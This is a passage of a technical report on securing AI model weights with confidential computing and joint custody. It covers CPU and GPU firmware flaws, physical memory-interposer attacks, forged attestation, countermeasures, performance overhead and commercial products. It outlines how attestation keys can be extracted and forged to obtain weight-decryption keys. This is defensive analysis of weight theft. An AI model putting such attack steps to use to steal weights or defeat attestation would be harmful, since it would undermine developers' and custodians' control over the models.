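Defenders can patch known flaws and have the broker reject machines below a minimum firmware version. AMD's chips make this check hard to evade because they derive the attestation key from a secret in the chip and the firmware's version numbers, so old firmware can't produce a newer version's key. If the copies run on leases, as described earlier, the broker can apply a new minimum to running copies at their next renewal.

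Small images offer some protection against flaws that nobody has found yet. CacheWarp and StackWarp demonstrate attacks on login programs and tools for gaining administrator rights, and an image that only runs inference needs neither. It does need encryption software, so it would still be exposed to the papers' attacks on private keys.

None of these measures stops someone who knows about a flaw before the manufacturer does. Google reported the microcode flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024. AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, 83 days later, and the two companies announced the flaw on 3 February 2025. Throughout those 83 days, a vulnerable server could have the newest available firmware and pass every check. AMD had been selling processors with SEV-SNP since 2021, so anyone who had found the flaw before Google did might have had more than three years to use it.

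GPU flaws can take as long. The Toronto team told NVIDIA about GPUBreach in November 2025, and the University of Toronto later wrote only that NVIDIA "may update its existing security guidance". CyberInsider reports that the GPUThor researchers told NVIDIA about their work on 29 April 2026 and kept it secret until the company updated its guidance in August.

AMD credits human researchers with finding all four of the AMD flaws described here, so none is confirmed to have been found by an AI system. AI tools that search firmware for flaws could help manufacturers find them before anyone exploits them. But attackers can use the same tools, and defenders must also test a patch and install it on thousands of servers.

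Until a flaw is fixed, adding custodians doesn't make the weights any safer, because the weights still end up in plaintext inside a TEE that an attacker can break. Custodians who learn of a serious flaw during this time can refuse to renew the leases, but this shuts down the service, possibly for months. They need to agree beforehand which flaws justify a shutdown, because the developer will lose money every day the service is down and will have good reason to argue that the flaw isn't serious enough.

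## Can someone with physical access to the machine break the protection?

A data center's operator can open a server and attach equipment to it, and in 2025 researchers published three attacks of this kind: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three use cheap hardware. Manufacturers eventually patch most software flaws, but no software update removes the weakness behind these attacks. They matter most when the operator is the one who wants a copy of the weights, because the operator controls the guards and locked doors that can keep strangers away from the servers.

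### Why repeated ciphertext gives away keys

Each attack uses an interposer, a device that sits between a processor and its memory and observes or alters the traffic. The processor encrypts data before it leaves the chip, so the device sees only ciphertext. However, the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, a weakness that HyperTheft exploited through software on AMD chips. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this deterministic encryption a major root cause of Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

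Suppose a program stores one digit at a fixed address, and an observer sees the ciphertexts K, Q, K, K, M. The first, third and fourth digits must be the same. If the observer also knows that the program always starts with 0, then K means 0 at this address. After enough matches like this, the observer has a dictionary for translating the ciphertext.

A dictionary only works if there are few possible values, so weights are a poor target. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, each holding eight two-byte weights. A block could have about 3 × 10^38 different values, so the observer's dictionary would almost never contain the right entry.

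A key is just as random, but software often handles it a few bits at a time. A signing program might split a 256-bit secret into 64 pieces of four bits. Each piece has only 16 possible values, and the program uses it to pick an entry from a table of 16 numbers that anyone can calculate. An observer who knows what each entry looks like when encrypted can see which one the program picks and recover the secret piece by piece.

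In ECDSA, a common signature method, this secret is a one-time number k. Each signature includes a value s, where

s = (h + r·d) / k (modulo n)

Here h is a hash of the signed message, r is another number in the signature, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Someone who learns k for a single signature can solve the equation for d, which permanently compromises the private key. Careful programmers write signing software so that its timing and memory accesses don't depend on the secret, but this doesn't help if an observer can recognize the values themselves.

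Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel gave this up on servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

### Battering RAM and WireTap

Lee, Jung and colleagues had already tapped the memory connection in 2020, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. They observed the addresses a protected program used, which the processor sends unencrypted. Chuang and colleagues say earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and that companies relying on TEEs often dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory exercises.

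Battering RAM's interposer cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works. It makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so the host can reach protected data through the second address. Intel's firmware checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts, but the interposer can create them later. Intel confirms that the researchers could read and write arbitrary memory that SGX, its older TEE for single programs, was supposed to protect. The attack also works against AMD's SEV-SNP.

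WireTap is a passive attack that uses a dictionary of the type described above. SecurityWeek reports that it extracted a server's SGX attestation key within 45 minutes. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with this key could "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without SGX's protection.

| Attack | Memory | Processors | Stated cost and time | What the researchers obtained |
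|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel third-generation Xeon (SGX), AMD (SEV-SNP) | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel third-generation Xeon (SGX) | Under $1,000, 45 minutes | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 (SGX, TDX), AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) | Under $1,000, about 15 minutes | Intel's key for certifying attestation keys, and private keys from protected programs |

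Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4 memory, which is older than the DDR5 in current servers. They also did not show whether Intel TDX, which protects the virtual machines that would load a large model, could withstand an interposer attack.

### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company, reported in October 2025 that they had built an interposer for DDR5 memory from second-hand parts. Besides physical access, the attack requires control of the server's operating system, so that the attacker can influence when the protected program runs and where its data goes. A data center's operator has both kinds of access. The 15-minute figure comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an undated survey whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual.

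The team attacked the Intel provisioning key, which is at the top of the chain on each Intel server and certifies the attestation key that signs the server's reports. SGX and TDX both use the provisioning key through the same small program. The researchers extracted the key by watching that program make one signature. They could then create and certify their own attestation keys and sign any report they liked on a computer with no TEE.

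The attacked server had every available update, and Intel's verification software gave it the best possible status, "UpToDate". The Ritual survey describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that passed with the same status. A release policy that requires current firmware would have accepted the forged report.

The team then tried the forged reports on working systems, including dstack, the system for managing keys in TEEs discussed earlier. Chuang and colleagues broke its protection for two applications, a tool for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both were supposed to run on a GPU in confidential mode, so the researchers also needed a report from NVIDIA hardware, and they used one from a GPU in a different computer. That report was genuine, so they didn't have to break the GPU or forge its signature. Nothing in the report tied the GPU to a particular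 virtual machine, so the workloads passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

Intel might be able to rewrite its signing program to hide the repeats, but this wouldn't be enough. Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from an application, the SGX program of a blockchain called Secret, and that key led to a master key shared by the whole network.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers turned on the setting that hides a guest's ciphertext from the host. The setting made no difference because an interposer doesn't get the ciphertext through the host. They extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. These keys belonged to the guest's software and did not include the chip's attestation key. According to Sakurai, Intel's attestation keys are exposed because they are held in main memory.

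*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes another attack on AMD's attestation keys, this one using only software. On third-generation EPYC processors, the attacker runs code on the chip's security processor and extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Someone with the seed should be able to calculate the key for any firmware version, so a broker could no longer tell old firmware from new. A patch could protect other chips from the attack, but it can't change a seed that the attacker already has.

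### What a forged attestation unlocks

The data key is useful only with the encrypted weights, so suppose a thief has copied those from cloud storage. Suppose also that the release policy accepts any genuine Intel processor with the right software. The thief buys a used server, extracts its provisioning key at home, and forges a report that contains the approved measurement and the thief's own one-time public key. The thief also rents a genuine GPU and forwards its response to the broker's challenge. The broker finds nothing wrong and encrypts the data key so that only the thief can read it.

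One compromised machine anywhere is enough to defeat the policy. The thief doesn't need physical access to the developer's servers, and the computer that decrypts the weights doesn't need an Intel processor.

A policy that accepts only individually listed chips stops this thief, because Intel's certificate ties each provisioning key to a particular chip. The chip in the server the thief bought isn't on the list, and its key can't sign for a chip that is.

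A list of permitted chips doesn't stop the operator, who has those chips. Suppose the custodians approve ten copies. The operator starts nine properly and answers the tenth challenge with a report forged using a key from one of the listed servers. The brokers' records show the expected ten releases, but the operator now has the data key and can run as many additional copies as their hardware allows.

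The operator may not need a forgery. They could record the message that carries the data key to a real virtual machine, then extract the one-time private key that decrypts the message. TEE.fail extracted the same type of private key from protected programs on both Intel and AMD hardware. Nobody has published this attack on a program that loads model weights, and extracting a key that the program uses only once would probably be harder, but a developer shouldn't count on it being impossible.

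The interposers in all three attacks attach to the server's ordinary memory modules, so none of the attacks reads a GPU's own memory. This makes the plaintext weights in an H100 harder to reach than the key that decrypts the stored copy.

### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks out of scope. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day as the research, says the new attack doesn't change the company's earlier position. Intel said in 2021 that its server encryption offered limited confidentiality against a physical attacker and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel therefore doesn't plan to list Battering RAM or WireTap in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. AMD's notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no mitigations.

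This position is consistent, and the manufacturers had published it before the attacks. They designed server TEEs for data centers, where the operator provides physical security. A hospital that trusts its cloud provider's physical security but worries about hackers still gets most of the protection it pays for.

Model weights are a different case if the operator is one of the people the protection is meant to stop. The TEE is supposed to remove the need to trust the operator, but its security depends on the operator keeping interposers out. Chuang and colleagues found the same problem in blockchain projects, which used TEEs explicitly to avoid trusting whoever ran the machines.

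The exclusion also conflicts with RAND's condition for SL4 that the TEE must protect against physical attacks. In 2024, RAND noted only that GPU TEEs failed this condition, but by the manufacturers' own account, current Intel and AMD server processors also fail it, even with every update installed. A developer can compensate with guards, cameras and locked cages, but RAND wanted the TEE itself to provide this protection. No confidential virtual machine on the market provides the tamperproof hardware that RAND lists as an option for SL5.

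Physical security at a large cloud company is still a serious obstacle for most people. The Ritual survey lists armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centers. An attacker would have to bring an interposer in, install it in a live server and get the results out, and several people might notice. That makes an attack by a lone technician risky, though 15 minutes isn't long. Physical security gives much less protection if the company's management orders the attack, because the people who notice work for the company.

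### Listing the approved chips

The quickest countermeasure is for the broker to accept only processors on a list of specific chips known to be in a safe place. Chuang and colleagues recommend this and report that several blockchain projects are introducing it. The Ritual survey found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled who could join or added such controls. Lists of chips are therefore already in use, though mainly in blockchains.

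Compiling a list is easy for one data center, but a developer who rents servers from several cloud companies needs a way to learn which chips belong to whom, and attestation doesn't provide one. On Google's cloud, for example, the survey found no signed statement that an Intel confidential virtual machine was running on Google's premises. Google publishes the firmware, so anyone could run it on their own server and produce an attestation that looks the same.

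Several schemes add a signature from someone who vouches for the machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's keys for cloud companies | AMD, for registered companies | AMD SEV-SNP | Available to cloud companies |
| Azure's certificates | Microsoft | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on Azure | In use |
| Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel SGX and TDX | Draft standard with early tools |
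| TEE Anchor | Any organization, for its own machines | Intel, AMD and Arm | Prototype |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Witnesses from several organizations | Individually inspected machines | Early operation |

The third is Intel's main response to the problem since October 2025. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a processor with a given identifier belongs to a named owner. The broker checks that the identifier matches the one in the attestation. In an undated post, Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced the first version of the tool for creating these statements, and it could only extract the identifiers. Sakurai's claim that Intel already ships this with its attestation software therefore seems premature.

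An old endorsement can also be misleading. Intel's tool makes endorsements last five years by default, and the standard has no built-in way to withdraw them. If a cloud company sells a server after two years, the server may appear to belong to the company for three more. A factory reset changes the identifier, but a dishonest buyer has no reason to do one, so the seller has to reset the server. Bronk and colleagues advise owners to use shorter lifetimes.

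Sakurai's TEE Anchor uses ordinary certificates and lets the organization revoke them itself. In tests, checking a certificate added about five milliseconds to attestation. TEE Anchor identifies machines by the processor's permanent identifier because attestation keys change with each security update, so using them would mean issuing new certificates each time.

Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the approved organization's own machines. Ownership endorsements have the same limit. They protect a cloud company's customers from an outsider using their own server, but not from the cloud company itself, which signs the endorsements.

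### Proving where a chip is

For joint control, the custodians need evidence about location that doesn't come only from the operator. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes one way to provide this, called Data Center Execution Assurance. It links the TEE's report to a trusted platform module (TPM) that the cloud company has certified. A TPM is a security chip or its virtual equivalent. An attacker then can't pass off a machine at home as one in the data center just by forging the processor's report. Sakurai objects that TPMs have had flaws too and that reading one takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. The delay is trivial for a model that starts once a month, but the flaws are a fair concern.

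Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance inspect a machine, confirm its location, and record its processor's identifier in a shared register. Adding an entry requires a majority vote. This is closer to what custodians need, because several independent organizations would have to be wrong or dishonest at once for a false entry to be added. According to the Ritual survey, only the human inspections were operating. The alliance had specified the TPM check and continuous monitoring but not deployed them, and the register had no public search interface.

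An inspection shows where a processor was on one day. The operator could attach an interposer the next morning without moving the processor, and the register would still be correct. The alliance also plans to use tamper-evident radio tags, which might reveal that someone has moved or opened a machine. Custodians who want to stop an operator from doing this would need something similar, along with their own cameras or staff on site.

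### Binding the processor's report to the GPU's

TEE.fail could use a borrowed GPU report because nothing tied the GPU's report to the processor's. Software can partly fix this. The processor's report includes a field that the virtual machine can fill with any data it chooses. The measured program could check the GPU over their encrypted connection and put a hash of the GPU's identity and report in that field. The broker could then confirm that the approved program had checked this particular GPU. Custodians can also list which GPUs belong with which processors.

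This works if the processor's report is genuine. An attacker with an extracted provisioning key can write the whole report and put any hash in the field. They could also connect a real GPU to a fake virtual machine, so that both reports describe the same computer. The broker would still send the data key to the fake virtual machine before any weights reached the GPU.

A stronger version would send the key straight to the GPU, because an interposer on the server's main memory couldn't capture a key that existed only inside the GPU. OpenAI's 2024 proposal to encrypt weights for particular GPUs is a step in this direction. In current NVIDIA systems, the virtual machine handles the key. Trusted I/O wouldn't change that, though it should make it easier to bind a GPU to one virtual machine. Brokers can improve that binding today, but keeping the key out of the processor's memory is still only a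 proposal.

### Encryption with integrity and freshness

Intel already sells processors with a partial defense, a mode that stores an authentication code with each piece of memory (Intel, 2025). The processor calculates the code from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key, and checks it on every read. If someone has altered the data or moved it from another address, the check fails. The code is 28 or 29 bits long (Intel gives both figures), so a random guess would succeed about once in several hundred million attempts.

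Intel recommends this mode against attacks like Battering RAM and offers it on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. An operator might prefer to leave it off because the codes take up memory that the server would otherwise use to correct errors, which makes the server less reliable.

The code doesn't help against WireTap or TEE.fail, because they read memory without changing it. The inputs Intel lists for the code also don't include a counter, so if an attacker saved an old value and its code and later put both back at the same address, the check should still succeed.

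A counter that increased with each write would solve both problems. Mixing it into the encryption would make the same value look different every time, so an observer couldn't build a dictionary. If the processor also checked the counter, it would detect an old value. NVIDIA's encrypted link between processor and GPU already uses counters, but messages on that link arrive in order and each channel needs only a few. Main memory needs a separate counter for every piece that a program can change. A seven-byte counter for each 64-byte piece would take up about 11% of the memory, and the processor would also have to protect the counters from tampering.

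Chuang and colleagues call for more research on doing this at server scale. It would need new processors, since Intel has told them it can't change the encryption engine with a microcode update. The new processors would make no difference until brokers rejected every older one.

### Enclosures that react to tampering

A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the hardware with sensors and erases the keys if someone opens or drills into it. Banks and certificate authorities already keep keys in small devices of this type, called hardware security modules. A key broker can run on one to protect the key that wraps the data keys. But the broker still has to send the data key to a server, where an interposer could capture it.

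The enclosure therefore has to cover the server as well. A server with eight GPUs uses several kilowatts, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure to cool it. Memory modules and power supplies also fail, and every repair would either erase the keys or require a procedure for switching off the sensors. An operator could abuse that procedure, so the custodians would have to control it. RAND's tamperproof device for SL5 avoids some of these problems because it is built for a single purpose, but in 2024 RAND still considered SL5 beyond anyone's reach.

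The Ritual survey also describes research on chips that resist tampering by their owner. In one project, the chip generates its signing key from tiny variations in its silicon, so it never has to store the key. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The project is due to take four years. The chip would make attestation much harder to forge, but it wouldn't protect a data key that another program had placed in ordinary memory.

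### RAND's secure inference data centers

RAND's August 2026 proposal covers the whole building. The facility would run models on purpose-built systems with as few features as possible. It would keep these systems strictly separate, using devices called data diodes for the one-way links between them. RAND also wants fixed software and restricted physical access.

This makes the weakness in the memory encryption harder to exploit but doesn't repair it. An attacker would need to get an interposer past the access controls, take control of a system whose software isn't supposed to change, and carry the key out. They would also need the encrypted weights, which the one-way links are meant to keep inside. In an ordinary deployment, the encrypted weights may be in cloud storage where many more people can copy them.

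RAND says organizations can build these facilities now with proven technology, but it recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes, so a working data center is still some way off. The restrictions make the facilities unsuitable for most commercial services, and RAND suggests them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

RAND designed the facility to resist the most capable foreign states, but joint control would also depend heavily on who controlled physical access. If the developer or a government controlled the access list, the maintenance crews and the cameras, it could let its own people in with an interposer. Custodians would need a share of that control, for example through a rule that nobody opens a server unless representatives of two independent organizations are in the room.

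## What does the protection cost, and who is using it?

Confidential computing on ordinary servers is much less burdensome than RAND's secure data centers would be. In recent tests, large models usually lost between 1% and 8% of their throughput (tokens produced per second). But small models on standard software can lose more than a third. None of these figures includes the overhead of starting a copy of a model, connecting several servers or training.

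### Speed on Blackwell GPUs

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, whose employer sells confidential computing but is independent of NVIDIA. In June 2026, they ran each test on the same server with the protection on and off, and changed nothing else. Their main model was MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model that has 229 billion weights and uses 6 billion of them for each token. The server handled 32 requests at once, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. Turning the protection on reduced throughput by 1.5% on four B200 GPUs. On eight, it reduced throughput by 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another.

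The loss is larger for short answers, rising to about 14% on eight GPUs with 256 tokens of output. The GPUs exchange most of their encrypted data while they read the prompt, and a long answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. A service that sorts emails into categories would therefore lose proportionally more than one that writes reports.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests on the B300, a later Blackwell chip. The tests used Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion weights, and every answer was 1,024 tokens long.

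| Requests at once | Throughput lost with 1,024-token prompts | Throughput lost with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises "98% of performance", but only two of these 14 settings reach that, and the average loss is 3.9%. NVIDIA also says it measured the wait for the first token, but its table doesn't include the results.

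The two sets of results agree fairly well. With 32 requests and 1,024 tokens in each direction, NVIDIA measured a 6.3% loss, while Asad and Grunseid, using a different chip and model, measured losses of 5.2% and 7.0% in two runs. NVIDIA has a commercial reason to publish flattering numbers, so similar results from someone else make its figures more credible.

Older results look much worse. Schambach and colleagues tested a version of Llama with 8 billion weights on an H200, a GPU from the same Hopper generation as the H100. Throughput fell by 62.8% with one request at a time and by 35.0% with 64 at once. They say earlier tests on the H100 showed the same pattern.

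Software and model size probably explain more of the improvement than the Blackwell chip does. Asad and Grunseid ran an 8-billion-weight model on one B200 with a standard release of the inference software SGLang, and the loss was 34% to 39%. When they ran a 72-billion-weight model on one B200 with a modified version of SGLang, the loss was under 1% at every load they tried, although it reached 6.5% for some combinations of long prompts and answers.

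### Where the time goes

The weights stay on the GPU once they are loaded, so generating text requires little bulk encryption. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, encryption took up only 0.5% of the processor's time during generation.

Most of the slowdown on a single GPU comes from launches, the small commands that each start one piece of the calculation. The processor sends the GPU a long series of them to produce a token. Protection increased the time per launch from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds because the processor has to send each one over an encrypted channel.

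Asad and Grunseid show how this adds up for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, serving eight requests on one B200. The model needed about 185 launches for each step, in which it produces one token per request:

185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

A step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it, so throughput fell by a third. With a larger model or a larger batch of requests, each launch does more work, but the extra delay per launch is still 12 microseconds. If the unprotected step had taken 45 milliseconds, the same total delay would have reduced throughput by about 5%.

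Engineers can also reduce the number of launches. With a CUDA graph, the software records a series of launches once, and the GPU then replays the series after a single command. In an artificial test with 181 launches per step, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. In protected mode, the GPU also stops and waits each time it copies finished tokens back to the processor. The inference software can avoid this wait by giving the copying to a separate thread.

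Encrypting NVLink traffic also slows down models that are spread across several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 10% to 18% and made small messages take about four times as long. Better software can't remove this slowdown, but it can send less data over the links. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and kept 94% of the throughput.

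How engineers divide a model between GPUs also matters. If they split the attention part of each layer, the GPUs have to combine their results at every layer. MiniMax-M2.7, divided this way, lost 14.5% with prompts of about 32,000 tokens and short answers, while Qwen3.5-397B, without that split, lost 1.9%. The need to combine results is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models are different.

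### Starting a copy, using several servers, and training

Attestation is quick: Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for the processor and GPU together. Their verifier ran on the same machine and already had Intel's certificates. They also skipped some checks, because their processors were pre-production models and the verifier didn't recognize all of the GPU's measurements. Attestation through a remote broker will take longer, but probably still seconds. With a 24-hour lease, a copy would attest once a day.

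Loading weights onto a protected GPU takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second from the processor to the GPU with protection, compared with 51.6 without it. At those speeds, filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200 takes 52 seconds instead of less than four. In another of their tests, the protected link reached about 10 gigabytes per second, which would reduce this to 18 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a copy that runs for weeks, but it matters more for a service that starts extra copies whenever demand rises. Waiting for human approval would matter even more, because if custodians take an hour to approve each start, the operator has to keep spare copies running.

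The biggest gap in the evidence may be the slowdown from connecting several servers, which Asad and Grunseid didn't measure. Large services often use RDMA, a method that lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly. NVIDIA's protected mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends, using the same slow encrypted transfers. A server with eight B200s has about 1.5 terabytes of usable GPU memory, so the two-terabyte model in the earlier examples wouldn't fit on one server unless the developer compressed it. For a model of that size, the losses may be higher than 1% to 8%.

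Asad and Grunseid tested training on one server with eight B200s. Each training step took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion weights, 24% longer when that model used 8-bit numbers for part of the work, and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights. A 13% slowdown would extend a 90-day training run to about 102 days. The slowdown would probably be larger for a run across thousands of GPUs, because it would also lose RDMA between servers.

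### Extra GPUs, lost tools and more staff

Suppose a developer serves its customers with 1,000 GPUs, and the protection reduces throughput by 5%. Each protected GPU does 0.95 times as much work as before, so the developer needs 1,000 / 0.95 ≈ 1,053 GPUs, or 53 more. With a 1.5% loss, it needs 16 more. With unmodified software and a 35% loss, it needs 539 more, so it would have good reason to modify the software first.

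Protection doesn't make each GPU use more power. Asad and Grunseid found that protected GPUs sometimes used less, because they spent more time waiting. The protection reserves about 700 megabytes of memory on each B200, less than half a percent of the total.

However, engineers lose some of their tools in protected mode. NVIDIA turns off detailed GPU profiling and precise timers because they could leak information through side channels. Some inference software uses those timers to find its fastest settings, so it can end up with slower ones unless engineers switch it to another clock. Slowdowns also become harder to diagnose. One of Asad and Grunseid's early runs showed a 16% loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%, because earlier jobs had left the GPU in a bad state, so they had to reboot the server between tests.

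Approving new software also takes recurring work, and code changes made for speed add to it. Asad and Grunseid wrote that the fix for copying tokens was not yet standard in the main inference programs, and they used a special version of SGLang. NVIDIA's tests also relied on code changes that it lists separately from the standard release. Auditors would have to read this code as well, and custodians would have to approve every update. If a developer updates its software weekly and three custodians each spend a day reviewing each update, the reviews take 156 working days a year.

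Custodians also have to be available to approve starts. Covering one custodian's role around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs, so covering five roles would take about 21 people. Approving starts only during office hours could save money, but then a crash at night might leave the service down until morning.

The hardware cost grows with the fleet, but the staffing cost may not. If a GPU costs $40,000 and an employee $200,000 a year, the 53 extra GPUs for the fleet of 1,000 cost about $2.1 million once, while the 21 employees cost $4.2 million every year. For a fleet of 100,000, the extra GPUs cost about $210 million, but the custodians might need no more staff than for the smaller fleet. Joint control is therefore relatively cheap for the largest developers, which also have the models that most need it.

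### Alternatives that need less trust in hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. If a developer encrypted its weights this way, an operator could run the model without having the plaintext weights, and only someone with the key could read the answers. An attacker using any of the three interposer attacks would gain nothing, because the server would never hold the key.

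Computing on encrypted numbers is slow because each multiplication takes far longer than it would on the original numbers. Each encrypted number also takes up far more space. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, writes that researchers seem to agree that trusted execution environments (TEEs) are the more practical option for private inference.

Multi-party computation splits the weights among several servers. Suppose a weight is 5 and the input is 3. One server's share of the weight is the random number 9, and the other's is −4. They calculate 9 × 3 = 27 and −4 × 3 = −12, and the two results add up to 15, which is 5 × 3. Neither server knows the weight. A real system uses remainders, as in Shamir's method, so that a share reveals nothing about the weight. The servers also have to keep the results of each layer split, because otherwise one of them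 could work out the weights from exact inputs and outputs, as in the interpretability example earlier.

Splitting the weights into shares held on separate servers suits joint control unusually well. Each custodian could run one server and stop the model by switching that server off, and nobody would have to trust a chip maker. But the servers have to exchange messages to compute the non-linear steps between layers. If a model has 100 layers and each needs ten exchanges of one millisecond, the exchanges alone take one second per token. Each custodian would also need enough hardware to run a model of the full size, and custodians who pooled their shares would get the plaintext weights.

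Other schemes keep only part of the model in a TEE and run the rest on an ordinary GPU. This saves money on protected hardware but still requires some. For the two-terabyte model, a TEE that holds 5% of the weights leaves 1.9 terabytes in plaintext. A thief could train replacements for the missing layers, probably for a small fraction of the original cost. Some schemes scramble the exposed weights, for example by shuffling the rows of each matrix, and the TEE unscrambles the results. If the developer started from a published model, a thief may be able to undo the shuffling by comparing the rows with the original. Each transfer between the TEE and the GPU also adds delay, and a 100-layer model with two transfers per layer makes 200 for every token. Since protecting the whole GPU now adds only a few percent of overhead, partial schemes make little sense for a developer with recent hardware.

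Zero-knowledge proofs don't make copied weights unusable, though they are sometimes grouped with methods that do. They let someone prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call this kind of guarantee integrity and distinguish it from confidentiality. TEEs can provide both.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released in November. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, it needed about 72 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary inference, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. This is less than the "several orders of magnitude" that Gloria Z gave for proofs of inference in June, but the fleet of 1,000 GPUs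 would still have to grow to roughly 72,000.

The machine that creates the proof also needs usable weights, so a thief who copied the weights from that machine could run the model. Custodians might still use occasional proofs to check that the operator is running the model they approved. Checking a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

### Products that lock the weights

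Confidential computing is already widely used, but mostly to protect customers' data. Gloria Z describes systems from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company, Tinfoil, that run AI models in TEEs so that the companies can't read their users' messages. In these systems, the user's software checks the attestation before it sends any data. To protect the weights, the model's owner has to check the attestation before releasing the decryption key.

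| Product | Status | What it protects | Who decides on the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's reference design | Published design | Weights and customers' data | A key broker, after attestation |
| Corvex Secure Model Weights | Early availability since March 2026 | Weights | The model's builder |
| OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview, September 2026 | Weights | A key broker, on the builder's conditions |
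| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Documented service | Customers' prompts and answers | The customer's software decides whether to send data |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Preview in April 2026 | Prompts and fine-tuning data, possibly weights | Unclear |

NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a design for companies that want to run somebody else's proprietary model on their own servers. NVIDIA says the design doesn't cover flaws in the application, attacks that make the service unavailable, or the security of networks and storage outside the TEE.

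Corvex sells a service based on the same NVIDIA and Intel technology, with open-source software to manage it. It says that the private key for receiving the data key never leaves the GPU's memory, and that plaintext weights never enter the server's main memory. If so, this would defeat the interposers described earlier, which read only main memory. But Corvex's announcement does not explain how this works, includes no speed figures and cites no outside test. It also describes the memory of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as "hardware-encrypted", which contradicts the better evidence about the H100 and B200.

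OPAQUE's standard addresses the same problem most directly. The company's chief platform officer told Help Net Security that the standard "protects the model from the customer". OPAQUE wrote it for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, for example in a cloud that keeps data inside one country.

The public release doesn't do this yet. Its 91 tests check only the protocol's logic, and the demonstration program runs the broker and the model's side in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder instead of a real key. Developers therefore need to test it separately on the machines they plan to use. OPAQUE points to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved that problem.

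Cohere's *Security Model* for its product Model Vault Encrypted describes protection for customers' prompts and answers, including from Cohere itself. The document doesn't describe withholding a key to the weights, although the product's name might suggest that the weights are locked. The product still has features that custodians would want, such as open-source software and reproducible builds. Cohere admits that some firmware from the chip makers and cloud companies is closed, so customers can't inspect it.

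A company that already runs its models this way has done most of what locking them requires. Its GPUs are in protected mode, its software has a known measurement, and the slowdown is the same whichever party checks the attestation. It still has to encrypt the stored weights, set up a broker and deal with the older plaintext copies. Commercial demand for privacy could therefore make weight protection cheaper. This is close to Gloria Z's argument that governance should build on products companies already have a reason to sell.

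### What the leading developers have said

Google has perhaps the strongest commercial reason to protect its weights, because it offers Gemini on machines in customers' own buildings. Hecht announced in 2025 that this service would use NVIDIA's confidential computing (*NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud*). Buck reported in April 2026 that the service was in preview on Blackwell GPUs (*NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*).

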